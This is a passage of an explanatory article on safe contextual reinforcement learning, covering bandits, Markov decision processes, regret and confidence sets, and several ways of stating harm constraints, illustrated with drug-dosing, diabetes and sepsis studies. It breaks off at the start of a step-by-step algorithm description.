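# Safe Contextual Reinforcement Learning: Personalised Decisions Under Safety Constraints

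## Personalised decisions, safety limits and learning by trial

Safe contextual reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning. Its methods choose actions for individual people or situations, learn from the results, and keep a measured harm within a stated limit while learning. Reinforcement learning means finding out which actions work by taking them and observing what follows. "Contextual" means that the best action may differ from one person to the next, and that the method has some information about the person before it chooses. Typical uses are drug dosing, health messages on a phone and chatbot replies.

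A clinic that gives the same drug to a stream of new patients illustrates most of the subject. For each patient, a clinician or a program looks at the test results, picks a dose between 0 (no drug) and 1 (the largest dose anyone would consider), and later observes how much the patient benefited and how toxic the drug was. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026) study almost exactly this problem in *Safety by Design*.

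The test results are the context, the dose is the action, benefit is the reward and toxicity is the cost. A policy is a rule that maps a context to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The clinic keeps reward and cost separate because it wants to maximise the reward while keeping the cost at or below a threshold, τ. The next section covers several ways to define this limit precisely. Until then, τ limits each patient's expected toxicity.

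Something has to connect test results to outcomes, or every patient would be a fresh start. The usual assumption is linear. Write $x$ for the patient's list of test results. An unknown list of weights $\theta^*$ gives the expected benefit of a full dose as $\langle x,\theta^*\rangle$, which means: multiply each result by its weight and add up. Another unknown list, $\mu^*$, does the same for toxicity. In Dragazis and Pacchiano's version a known rising curve $g$, with $g(0)=0$ and $g(1)=1$, scales both outcomes with the dose $a$:

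$$\text{reward} = g(a)\,(\langle x,\theta^*\rangle + \text{noise}), \qquad \text{cost} = g(a)\,(\langle x,\mu^*\rangle + \text{noise}).$$

Suppose there are two test results, inflammation and kidney impairment, each scored from 0 to 1, and take $g(a)=a$. Let the benefit weights be 0.9 and 0, the toxicity weights 0.1 and 0.7, and τ = 0.3. A patient with inflammation 0.8 and kidney impairment 0.6 has an expected benefit of 0.72 at full dose and an expected toxicity of 0.08 + 0.42 = 0.50, so the largest permitted dose is 0.6. A patient with the same inflammation but a kidney score of 0.1 has an expected toxicity of 0.15 at full dose and can receive the full dose. This calculation requires the weights, which the clinic has to learn by treating patients.

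### Contextual bandits and Markov decision processes

The problem is a contextual bandit if each patient comes once and one patient's dose does not affect who comes next. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". In the basic problem, a gambler must decide which of several machines to play without knowing their payouts. In the contextual version, the gambler gets some information before each play. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) applies this method to Yahoo's front page. The program observes the user and the available articles, shows one article, records whether the user clicks, and updates its estimates. On a log of more than 33 million events, the algorithm got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit algorithm that ignored context.

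The bandit model fits poorly when the same patient is treated repeatedly. In type 1 diabetes, insulin given at noon changes the patient's blood sugar at the mid-afternoon decision. *Estimating Dynamic Treatment Regimes in Mobile Health Using V-learning* (2016) therefore treats blood-sugar control as a Markov decision process. This model has a set of states (here, the patient's possible conditions), a set of actions, a probability $p(s'\mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward for each step. A policy maps the current state to an action. The aim is to maximise the total reward over the whole course of treatment, so a dose with the best immediate effect can be a poor choice if it leaves the patient in a worse state for the next decision.

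A bandit is a simpler special case of a Markov decision process, and is useful when data is limited. *Power Constrained Bandits* (2020), a paper on mobile health studies, notes that full Markov decision processes may be hard to learn from the amount of data such studies produce. *Action Centered Contextual Bandits* (2017) defends the simplification where an action has little effect on later contexts, such as deciding whether to send a medication reminder. The simplification is reasonable for occasional reminders, but less so if repeated reminders lead people to mute the app.

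Two extensions of the Markov decision process share the abbreviation CMDP, which causes real confusion in the literature. A constrained Markov decision process attaches a cost to each step and limits the expected total. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit the framework to Altman's work of 1999. With a single cost it reads

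$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le\tau,$$

where $r$ is the reward, $c$ the cost, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. Nothing in this definition is personal: every patient can follow the same dynamics.

A contextual Markov decision process is a family of Markov decision processes, one for each context, and it need not include a cost. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015) proposed it in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*. One of their examples is diabetes, where age and sex influence how a patient's sugar levels change over time. They argue against adding age to the state because it stays fixed during an episode. No patient would move between states with different ages, so the enlarged model would split into unconnected parts. In their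 main setting, the context is hidden and the program has to infer it from behaviour.

*Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information* (Modi, Jiang and colleagues, 2017) studies the case where the clinic can read the context before treatment starts. The difficulty is that one patient provides too little data to learn from, while the pooled data of all patients are mostly irrelevant to any one of them. The paper's first algorithm assumes that patients with similar test results respond similarly, so it divides the space of possible contexts into small neighbourhoods and learns one Markov decision process for each.

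The guaranteed limit on the number of badly treated episodes grows in proportion to the number of neighbourhoods, and Modi and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid this growth under the similarity assumption alone. With ten divisions per test, one test makes 10 neighbourhoods and five tests make 100,000. The limit is lower under the stronger assumption that each patient is a mixture of a few basic types, with mixing proportions that the clinic can read from the context. Modi and Tewari (2019), in *No-regret Exploration in Contextual Reinforcement Learning*, later allowed more flexible links between context and dynamics.

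These algorithms maximise reward with no limit on harm. The neighbourhood algorithm assigns the highest possible reward to any state in which it has not yet tried every treatment often enough, which steers patients towards whatever is least tested. Modi and Tewari suggest in their introduction that clinics could refer difficult and rare cases to experts, but this is not part of the algorithm.

### Why learning requires risk

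After giving a patient a dose of 0.4, the clinic sees the benefit and toxicity of that dose, but not what 0.7 would have done for the same person. Li and colleagues stress this point for news articles, where a click on the displayed article gives no direct information about the others. If the first three patients on 0.7 happen to do badly, a program that always picks the dose with the best average so far may never try 0.7 again, and so never correct its mistaken estimate. To avoid this, the program must sometimes explore, which means choosing an action that looks worse, or whose effects are poorly known, in order to learn about it. The simplest scheme picks an action at random for a small fraction of people and the apparent best for everyone else.

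A failed exploration may only lose a click when a system recommends news articles, but in a clinic or on a robot it can cause the harm that the safety limit is meant to prevent. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021), a survey, attributes the problem to the need to pick inputs with unpredictable consequences in order to learn about them. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) points out that the standard guarantees assume the learner can eventually get from any state back to any other. Most physical systems would break before any reasonable amount of exploration had taken place, and broken machines and some patients do not return to their earlier state.

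In Dragazis and Pacchiano's model, a dose of zero is always safe because it causes no toxicity, but it produces no information about $\theta^*$ or $\mu^*$. Because the noise shrinks along with the dose, any dose above zero, however small, is as informative as a full one, so the learner can explore with unusually little toxicity. This depends on knowing the dose-response curve $g$ beforehand and on small doses having proportionally small noise, and a clinic cannot assume either for a new drug.

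### Regret

Regret measures the price of learning. It is the total reward lost compared with the best policy that obeys the same constraint. Hu, Simchi-Levi and Azizan (2025), in *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression*, write it for $T$ patients as

$$\text{Reg}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\big[f^*(X_t,\pi^*)-f^*(X_t,\pi_t)\big].$$

Here $X_t$ is the context of patient $t$, $f^*$ is the true expected reward, $\pi_t$ is the policy used for that patient, and $\pi^*$ is the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost is at most τ in every context.

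For the patient with poor kidneys, the best permitted dose is 0.6, which has an expected benefit of 0.432. A clinic that gives 0.4 obtains 0.288, so this patient adds 0.144 to the regret. The calculation leaves out the benefit of 0.72 at full dose because no policy that obeys the safety limit could obtain it. If regret were measured against the full dose, even a clinic that knew everything and obeyed the limit would add 0.288 for every such patient.

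For many algorithms, the proven bound on regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, so the average loss per patient shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$ and is ten times smaller after 10,000 patients than after 100. But regret measures only reward. A clinic that broke the limit by giving this patient the full dose would have a regret of −0.288, lower than the zero regret of the best safe choice. A regret bound is therefore of little use in this field without a separate guarantee about cost.

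### Confidence sets and the upper-confidence rule

To explore sensibly a program has to know how much it does not know. A confidence set is the collection of models still consistent with the data, built so that it contains the true model with a chosen probability. In the simplest case it is an interval around an average. Leave the test results aside for a moment and let the clinic use two doses, with benefit and toxicity both scored from 0 to 1. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, give a formula for the half-width of the interval after $n$ patients on a dose. Adapted to scores between 0 and 1, it is

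$$\frac12\sqrt{\frac{1+n}{n^2}\left(1+2\ln\frac{K\sqrt{1+n}}{\delta}\right)},$$

where $K$ is the number of doses and $\delta$ the accepted probability that some interval is wrong. With $K=2$ and $\delta=0.05$ the half-width is 0.54 after 10 patients, 0.18 after 100 and 0.06 after 1,000. Textbook intervals would be narrower, but they assume independent data collected according to a fixed plan. Here earlier outcomes influence which dose the next patient receives, and the formula allows for that.

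Suppose the clinic's records look like this:

| Dose | Patients | Mean benefit | Benefit interval | Mean toxicity | Toxicity interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.32 to 0.68 | 0.10 | 0 to 0.28 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 0.45 | 0 to 0.99 | 0.20 | 0 to 0.74 |

The upper-confidence rule chooses the action whose reward interval has the highest upper end. Here that is the 0.6 dose, which has a lower average benefit but, given the data so far, could still be much better. If it is better, the clinic gains. If its average stays at 0.45, the interval narrows as more patients receive it, and after 60 patients its upper end drops below 0.68 and the program goes back to 0.3. The rule performs well on regret because it spends few trials on actions that the data have already ruled out.

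The rule also does not use the toxicity columns. With τ = 0.3, the data are enough to certify the lower dose as safe, but they are compatible with a toxicity of 0.74 for the higher dose, to which the rule has just assigned fifty more patients. The methods in later sections keep the optimism about reward and add pessimism about cost.

With test results back in the picture, the interval depends on the patient as well as the dose. Li and colleagues give each action $a$ its own estimated weights $\hat\theta_a$ and choose

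$$a_t=\arg\max_a\left(x^\top\hat\theta_a+\beta\sqrt{x^\top A_a^{-1}x}\right).$$

The first term is the estimated reward. In the second, $A_a$ is a matrix that adds up the contexts of everyone who has received action $a$, and the square root is smaller when the patient resembles more of them. Data from fifty patients with healthy kidneys narrow the interval for the next such patient but barely narrow it for someone with kidney disease. The multiplier $\beta$ comes from the chosen error probability, and in Li and colleagues' formula it is about 2.4 for $\delta=0.05$. They say this value may be larger than necessary and that tuning it can increase clicks. Reducing it is harmless for clicks, but in an interval for toxicity it gives up the guarantee that came with the original value.

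### Where the subject came from

Medical problems motivated some of the early work on bandits. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) dates the field to a 1933 paper by Thompson. Robbins gave the problem its modern form in 1952, Lai and Robbins established the slowest possible growth rate of regret in 1985, and Auer and colleagues published the upper-confidence algorithm with a finite-time guarantee in 2002. According to *From Ads to Interventions*, Michael Woodroofe wrote the first paper on contextual bandits in 1979, motivated by clinical trials, and Langford and Zhang introduced the term "contextual bandits" in 2008. By then the main applications were online advertising and news, but mobile health has since renewed interest in medical uses.

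Statisticians meanwhile developed dynamic treatment regimes, which *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Wang and Tom, 2026) traces to Murphy and Robins. A regime is a sequence of decision rules, one for each stage of treatment, and each rule uses the patient's whole history so far. Researchers usually estimate the best regime from existing data. If the data are ordinary medical records, they must assume that the records contain everything relevant that influenced the doctors' choices. The method in *DTR Bandit* (2020) instead learns a regime while patients are being treated, so each decision affects both the patient's later prospects and what the researchers observe next.

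The explicit limit on harm came from constrained Markov decision processes. Early work on safe reinforcement learning often changed the objective instead, for instance by maximising the worst-case outcome or penalising variable outcomes. Kushwaha and colleagues describe the constrained form as the prevalent one in recent years. Robotics research added the requirement that the limit hold during learning as well as after it. Moldovan and Abbeel's test problems included exploring Martian terrain, where no one can free a stuck rover.

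Dose-finding now draws on several of these traditions. *Learning the Maximum Tolerated Dose for Continuous Toxicity via Monotone Bayesian Trees* (2026) lists a bandit rule by Shen and colleagues (2020) that maximises total efficacy during a trial under a toxicity constraint. It also lists a safety-constrained bandit for mealtime insulin, which Demirel and colleagues (2022) tried on simulated patients. In *Risk-inclusive Contextual Bandits for Early Phase Clinical Trials*, Kanrar, Li and colleagues (2025) use Thompson's method, in which the program draws a model at random according to its current probability and acts as if that model were true. They run one sampler for efficacy and another for safety, and report better dose allocation than randomisation or a contextual bandit based on efficacy alone.

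## Ways of stating a safety constraint

So far, τ has limited each patient's expected toxicity. Many published methods limit other quantities, and a policy that meets a "10% limit on adverse events" under one definition can far exceed it under another.

### Average limits and limits in every context

The loosest common form limits the expected cost averaged over everyone the policy treats. Write $c(x,\pi)$ for the expected cost of policy $\pi$ for a person with context $x$. The limit is

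$$\mathbb{E}_X\big[c(X,\pi)\big]\le\tau.$$

Suppose a drug causes an adverse event in 2% of patients with healthy kidneys and 18% of patients with poor kidneys, and the two groups are equally large. The average risk is 10%, so giving the drug to everyone meets a 10% limit on the average, even though the risk for patients with poor kidneys is almost twice that limit.

An algorithm that maximises reward will use this freedom whenever doing so increases reward. *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (Scauda, Freidling and Zhao, 2026) reviews the textbook solution to such budget problems, which is to rank groups by benefit per unit of cost and treat them in that order until the budget runs out. If patients with poor kidneys gain a lot from the drug, the healthy group's low risk offsets their high risk.

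A per-decision constraint, which many papers call "stage-wise", rules this out by applying the limit to each context separately:

$$c(x,\pi)\le\tau\quad\text{for every context } x.$$

With τ = 10%, the clinic can still give the drug to some patients with poor kidneys, but not to all of them. In the version that Hu and colleagues use, the limit applies to the expected risk under the policy's action probabilities, before an action is picked. Suppose the standard treatment has a risk of 2%. A policy that tosses a fair coin between the two treatments for each patient with poor kidneys has an expected risk of 0.5 × 18% + 0.5 × 2% = 10%, and so complies, even though about half of these patients take a drug whose 18% risk is above the limit. The stricter alternative is to apply the limit to the chosen action itself.

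Either version protects a group separately only if the records distinguish it from other groups. If the clinic does not measure kidney function, both groups share one context and the 10% average again meets the limit.

Medical statisticians often work with average limits. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimens Subject to Stagewise Risk Controls*, extend them to treatment in several stages. With $Y_t$ for the benefit and $R_t$ for the adverse events at stage $t$, they look for the treatment rules that solve

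$$\max\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t Y_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[R_t]\le\tau_t\ \text{ for every stage } t.$$

"Stagewise" in the paper's title means that each stage of treatment has its own limit. Within a stage, the limit still applies to the average over patients, so the kidney example would satisfy it.

Such problems are hard because early treatment can change the risks that patients face later. Liu and colleagues assume that the adverse events of a stage depend on that stage's treatment, not on earlier ones. This lets them work backwards from the last stage, solving a problem with a single limit each time. The assumption is reasonable for low blood sugar after insulin but fails for toxicity that builds up over time. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that delayed risks need a different method.

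They tried the method on records from DURABLE, a randomised trial of insulin treatments for type 2 diabetes. Patients started on either a long-acting insulin or a more intensive insulin mix. After 24 weeks, those whose HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar over recent months) was still too high moved at random to a stronger regimen. The reward was the fall in HbA1c, and the limits applied to the frequency of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar). Without limits, the learned rules lowered HbA1c by an estimated 1.71 points, with 1.04 hypoglycaemic episodes per four weeks in the first stage and 0.35 in the second. With the tightest limits, the fall was 1.47 points, with 0.84 and 0.31 episodes. These limits therefore reduced the benefit by about a seventh, and the episodes by about a fifth in the first stage and a tenth in the second.

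The rules without a limit started every patient on the insulin mix. Under a first-stage limit of 1.005 episodes, only 51% started on it, and the share fell from 63% of patients with a starting HbA1c between 7 and 8 to 46% of those between 9 and 10. Patients with worse blood sugar were less likely to get the intensive treatment. Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis on 100 random splits of the data, and the median estimate for this rule was 0.92 episodes. But the estimate was more than 0.1 from the median in half of the splits, so it probably exceeded the limit in some of them.

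### Limits on rare and severe outcomes

An expected cost hides how outcomes vary between people with the same context. Let $C$ be the cost that a patient actually experiences. A probability limit reads

$$\Pr(C>\tau\mid x,\pi)\le\varepsilon.$$

For a yes-or-no adverse event, this is the same as limiting the expected cost to ε, because the expected cost is the probability of the event. The two forms differ when harm varies in severity.

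Suppose 96% of patients have a toxicity of 0.1 on either of two drugs. The other 4% have a toxicity of 0.35 on drug A and 1.0 on drug B, where 1.0 means death. With τ = 0.3, both drugs easily pass a limit on expected toxicity, since the averages are 0.11 and 0.136. Both also pass a probability limit with ε = 5%, because 4% of patients exceed 0.3 on each drug and the limit does not distinguish a slight excess from a death.

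A limit on conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, does distinguish between the two drugs. It caps the average cost among the worst-off patients. For the worst-off 5%, that average is 0.30 on drug A and 0.82 on drug B. Kushwaha and colleagues suggest such limits for treatments with rare but severe side effects. These limits require much more data, because records of 1,000 patients contain only 50 from the worst-off 5%.

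### Limits over a whole course of treatment

When the same person receives many decisions, the usual constraint comes from the constrained Markov decision process, which requires the expected discounted sum of costs over the episode to stay at or below τ. According to *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), this constraint is popular partly because the cost has the same mathematical form as the reward, so the same methods can estimate both.

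This limit does not restrict when harm occurs, and it allows some patients twice the permitted total if others have none. Discounting also gives later harm less weight. With γ = 0.9, an adverse event at step 20 has 12% of the weight of one at the start. This is hard to justify for a stroke, though it may be suitable for a payment.

*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists two stricter alternatives. One limits the probability that the accumulated cost exceeds a threshold, $\Pr(\sum_t c_t>\tau)\le\varepsilon$. The other limits the cost at every step, which prevents a policy from concentrating all its permitted cost in a short period. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also describes a version that drops the expectation and requires the total cost to stay below the threshold in practically every episode.

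Algorithms for limiting expected totals are easier to find than algorithms for limiting probabilities, but a limit on an expected total can enforce a limit on a probability. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which deals with walking and flying robots, gives a way to do this. Suppose a robot should have at most a probability δ of entering an unsafe state during steps 0 to $T$. The method assigns a cost of $1-\delta/(T+1)$ to each step in an unsafe state and $-\delta/(T+1)$ to each step in a safe one. Over the $T+1$ steps, the total cost is the number of unsafe steps minus δ. If the expected total is at most zero, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ. The probability of at least one unsafe step is also at most δ, because it cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps.

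A policy can meet the probability limit without meeting the converted limit. If δ = 5%, a robot with a 4% chance of falling and then spending ten steps on the ground meets the probability limit, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.4, eight times what the converted limit allows. The conversion is therefore conservative and can reject acceptable policies. With discounting, it is only approximate, though the error vanishes as γ approaches 1.

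### A floor relative to existing practice

Sometimes nobody can name an acceptable level of harm, but there is an existing practice that people accept. Its rule is the baseline policy $\pi_b$, and the constraint is a floor on the new policy's reward. With $f(x,\pi)$ for expected reward, a common form is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} f(X_t,\pi_t)\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\sum_{t=1}^{n} f(X_t,\pi_b)\quad\text{for every } n.$$

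If existing practice gives an average benefit of 0.5 and α is 0.1, the clinic must have accumulated at least 45 units of benefit after 100 patients, compared with the 50 that existing practice would have produced. Experiments can therefore reduce the total benefit by up to 5 units, which is equivalent to ten patients receiving no benefit. Bandit algorithms with this kind of constraint are called conservative bandits, and a later section explains how they satisfy it.

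This constraint needs no separate cost measure, which helps when records contain only one outcome. It also carries over any flaws in the baseline. If the baseline practice serves one group of patients badly, a new policy can meet the constraint for that group while serving it just as badly.

### Counterfactual harm

A policy can meet a floor on total benefit and still cause large losses to individuals. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) gives the example of an intervention that helps 60% of a group and harms the other 40% by the same amount. The average improves, so a decision-maker who looks only at averages treats everyone. A limit on counterfactual harm is instead based on comparing each person's outcome with what would have happened to the same person under another treatment.

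Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define it for repeated decisions. Let $Y_t(a)$ be the outcome that a patient would have at step $t$ under treatment $a$, and $Y_t(a')$ the outcome under a reference treatment $a'$. For patients in state $x$, the harm rate is

$$\text{HR}(x;a,a')=\Pr\big(Y_t(a)<Y_t(a')\mid X_t=x\big).$$

They illustrate it with four imaginary patients who face a choice between surgery and medication twice. Operating on all four both times gives a total outcome of 18 + 12 = 30. Each time, surgery leaves two of the four worse off than medication would have, so the harm rate is 1/2. If everyone gets medication the second time, the total drops to 18 + 11 = 29, but two patients avoid a worse outcome and the harm rate falls to 1/4.

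The example works because its inventors wrote down both outcomes for every patient. Real records contain one. To estimate a harm rate anyway, Li, Wu and Shi assume a form for the joint distribution of the two outcomes. In the normal (Gaussian) case,

$$\text{HR}(x;a,a')=\Phi\!\left(\frac{r(x,a')-r(x,a)}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_{a'}^2-2\rho\,\sigma_a\sigma_{a'}}}\right).$$

Here $r(x,a)$ is the average outcome of treatment $a$ in state $x$, and $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_{a'}$ are the standard deviations under the two treatments. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $\rho$ is the correlation between a patient's two potential outcomes. A high $\rho$ means that patients who do well on one treatment would also do well on the other.

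The share of patients harmed depends heavily on ρ. Suppose a new treatment has an average outcome of 6 and the old one has an average of 5, with a standard deviation of 2 for both. The new treatment harms 36% of patients if ρ = 0, 31% if ρ = 0.5 and 13% if ρ = 0.9. If ρ = 1, every patient gains exactly one unit, so none are harmed.

No amount of data can settle which of these is true, because no patient's record shows the outcomes under both treatments. Even a perfect randomised trial gives only the distribution of outcomes under each treatment separately. If 60% of patients recover on a new drug and 50% on the old one, the new drug may have saved 10% and harmed no one, but the trial results would be the same if it had saved 50% and harmed 40%.

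Scauda and colleagues discuss an invented example by Mueller and Pearl in which a treatment lowers the death rate by 28 percentage points in both women and men. It harms none of the women, but among the men it saves 49% and kills 21% who would otherwise have lived. Mueller and Pearl could determine these figures only by adding a second dataset in which people chose their own treatment. Scauda and colleagues note that this is rarely possible in practice.

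Li, Wu and Shi recommend trying a range of values for ρ. Their algorithm subtracts β times the estimated harm rate from each recorded outcome, then learns a policy from the adjusted records. A larger β corresponds to a lower limit on accumulated harm. They applied the algorithm to HIV treatment with four drug combinations, one of which was the reference, using data on 8,916 synthetic patients over 60 months, although they describe this as a real-world application. The table gives their estimates for ρ = 0.

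| Policy | Outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores harm | 6.063 | 0.268 |
| Penalty β = 3 | 5.324 | 0.122 |
| Penalty β = 5 | 5.112 | 0.081 |
| Penalty β = 7 | 5.095 | 0.065 |
| Random treatment | 3.360 | 0.339 |
| Past treatment | 3.345 | 0.383 |

With β = 5, the estimated harm rate falls by 70% and the outcome by 16%. The harm estimate comes from the same Gaussian formula that the algorithm is designed to lower, so it doesn't independently confirm that this is a good trade-off. The sensitivity analysis is also hard to interpret, because the policy that ignores harm has a harm rate of 0.268 at ρ = 0, 0.5 and 1, although by the formula it should change with ρ.

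The poor result for past treatment also means little, because Li, Wu and Shi assigned treatments for that row by their overall frequency in the data, without regard to the patient's condition. Unsurprisingly, this does about as well as random choice, and it does not show that doctors would do as badly.

Scauda and colleagues avoid choosing ρ by planning for the worst case. They maximise average benefit while limiting the largest harm, relative to the baseline policy, that is compatible with the data. In one example, switching treatment raises the success rate from 15% to 65% in one group and from 55% to 95% in another. The first group gains more on average, but up to 15% of its members could fail on the new treatment when they would have succeeded on the old one. In the second group, at most 5% could be harmed this way, because only 5% fail on the new treatment. The second group therefore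 has the larger gain per unit of possible harm and gets the new treatment first. In a reanalysis of the I-SPY2 breast cancer trial, they show that counting harm this way may change which treatments researchers should stop pursuing for which patients.

Jin and Egami's method needs no model of outcomes when the data come from a randomised experiment. It treats a new person only if a statistical test rejects the possibility of harm at level α. The test relies on observed outcomes, which, when they are either good or bad, rule out harm to a treated person who did well but not to one who did badly. The method guarantees that the probability of treating and harming a new person is at most α, so the expected number of people treated and harmed among $m$ new people is at most $m\alpha$.

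That probability is an average over the whole population, so the problem with averages applies here too. With α = 10%, a policy could satisfy the constraint while treating a quarter of the population and harming 40% of those it treats.

In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) object to the concept itself. Their invented example compares three ways of handling latent tuberculosis, with outcomes ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (cure without side effects).

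| Option | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (rank 1); 5/6 keep the latent infection (rank 4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively resistant tuberculosis (rank 2); 1/2 recover with side effects (rank 5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (rank 3); 1/6 recover without side effects (rank 6) |

Strong antibiotics give at least half of the patients a better outcome than no treatment, and weak antibiotics give at least half a better outcome than strong ones. But weak antibiotics leave at least two thirds of patients worse off than no treatment would. A clinic that replaced its reference treatment after each apparent improvement would therefore end up with a worse treatment than it started with. Keeping the reference treatment fixed avoids this drift, but someone has to decide which treatment to use as the reference.

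The paradox arises because the harm rate measures how many people are worse off but not by how much. It cannot occur when every outcome is either good or bad, with no degrees. Li, Wu and Shi also define a harm value, the expected size of the loss, which accounts for severity but still depends on ρ.

Sawant and Stensrud prefer to score each outcome and compare average scores. This always gives a consistent ranking, and a randomised trial is enough to estimate it. But they also show that suitable scores can put the three options in any order, so the difficult judgement becomes how to score the outcomes. An average score also cannot represent a special duty towards the people whom a treatment would harm, which was the original reason for the concept.

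### Where limits come from

Some limits come from clinical guidelines. Consensus goals in diabetes care include spending less than 4% of the time (about 58 minutes a day) with blood sugar below 70 mg/dL, and less than 1% (about 14 minutes) below 54 mg/dL. In this section's terms, both goals limit each patient's accumulated cost. *Comparison of the Continuous Glucose Monitoring Profiles* (2026) uses them to compare four drugs. Regulators set other limits, such as the maximum dose on a drug's label. A program can check a dose against the label before giving it, but it has to learn from data whether that dose will keep the patient's blood sugar above 54 mg/dL.

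Patients may want different limits from the ones their doctors would choose. One person with diabetes may fear blindness most, while another may care more about avoiding injections or nausea. Mayo Clinic's *Patient Preferences for Second-line Type 2 Diabetes Medication Treatment Outcomes* describes a study in which patients rank possible outcomes. The researchers turn each ranking into a personal weighted score to compare four drugs by what that patient values.

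A weighted score trades benefit against harm, whereas a constraint forbids harm above a threshold τ. Liu and colleagues object to scores because the weights are subjective and do not strictly control risk. The choice of τ is also subjective, but a doctor can probably explain "at most one episode a month" to a patient more easily than a set of weights. A constraint could also reflect preferences directly if τ differed from person to person.

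Experts often follow limits that nobody has written down. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning tries to infer these limits from records of what experts did. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (Fang, Liu and Gong, 2024) applies the method to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

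The method infers a cost function, which assigns a cost to a course of treatment given the patient's history. It assumes that doctors pursue a known reward, here a better organ-failure score, within unrecorded limits. If a course of treatment appears to offer more reward than doctors ever obtained, they presumably had a reason to avoid it. Fang and colleagues train a model on the hospital records and use it to generate treatment courses with unrealistically high rewards. A neural network then learns to give the generated courses a high cost and the doctors' courses a low one. Finally, an ordinary constrained algorithm learns a policy that keeps the inferred cost below a threshold.

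An earlier algorithm without constraints recommended vasopressor doses above 0.75 μg per kilogram per minute in 7.4% of cases, against 2.3% for the doctors. In 21% of cases it changed the dose by more than 0.75 from one decision to the next, against 2.5% for the doctors. The new policy, which used the inferred cost, did neither, and the highest dose it recommended was 0.11. That is near the bottom of the range that Fang and colleagues give as typical, 0.1 to 0.2, though they call the result appropriate and not overly conservative.

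The evidence that patients would do better under the constrained policy is weak. Fang and colleagues took equal numbers of patients who had survived and died, and selected the half whose actual doses were closest to the policy's recommendations. Of these, 60.0% had survived. The figure was 51.2% for the earlier algorithm and 58.9% for the new algorithm without the inferred cost, so nearly all of the improvement came from the new algorithm rather than the cost. The measure also favours policies that recommend low doses, because less severely ill patients need less vasopressor and survive more often. Of two standard methods for estimating a policy's value from past records, one ranked the constrained policy best of all the policies tested and the other ranked it worst.

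Fang and colleagues assume that the doctors were optimal, both in pursuing the reward and in respecting the limits, and acknowledge that this may be false. The records show what doctors did but not why, so the method cannot distinguish caution from error. If doctors avoid a useful drug out of habit, or because the hospital rarely stocks it, the method infers that the drug is dangerous. If they routinely undertreat one group of patients, it classifies an adequate dose for that group as a violation. It also assigns a low cost to a harmful routine because the doctors follow it.

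### When the measured cost misses the harm

Every constraint in this section limits a quantity that someone chose to measure. Before inferring costs from records, Fang and colleagues wrote a cost function by hand. It added a cost of 1 for giving more than 2,000 mL of fluid in four hours and a cost of 1 for a vasopressor dose above 1 μg per kilogram per minute. These are sensible limits for preventing an overdose. However, the policy trained with them never recommended more than 0.0011 μg of vasopressor, about a hundredth of the lowest typical dose. It never recommended an excessive dose or a sudden change, but it would have left patients in shock practically untreated.

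Fang and colleagues blame the crude cost function, which penalises a slight excess as much as a large one and ignores how much an individual patient can tolerate. It also does not penalise giving too little, which can be fatal in septic shock.

In diabetes, a limit on average blood sugar can miss differences between drugs in the risk of low blood sugar. *Comparison of the Continuous Glucose Monitoring Profiles* found no difference in average glucose between four drugs among patients with similar HbA1c. But patients on two of them, glargine and glimepiride, had more variable blood sugar and spent more time below 70 mg/dL.

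Counting hypoglycaemic episodes directly, as Liu and colleagues did in the DURABLE data, is better but still measures harm imperfectly. They took logarithms of the counts because a few patients had extremely many episodes. On a logarithmic scale, going from 20 episodes to 40 counts about as much as going from 5 to 10, which understates the harm to the patients who had the most episodes. A plain count also gives an episode that causes only shakiness the same weight as one that causes a coma.

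## Choosing the best action that is probably safe for this person

The upper-confidence rule picks whichever treatment might turn out best and ignores toxicity. A clinic that has chosen a measure of toxicity and a threshold can first discard every treatment that might be too toxic for the patient, then apply the rule to the rest. Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues called this combination "optimistic-pessimistic" in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (2020), and most algorithms for per-decision constraints use some form of it.

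### One patient at a time

Before the first patient arrives, the clinic needs a safe action, one whose expected cost $c_0$ it already knows to be below τ. A standard low dose will do, or no drug at all. The program then goes through the same steps for every patient:

1. Fit one model of reward and one of cost to the records of all earlier patients.
2. Build a confidence set around each fitted model.
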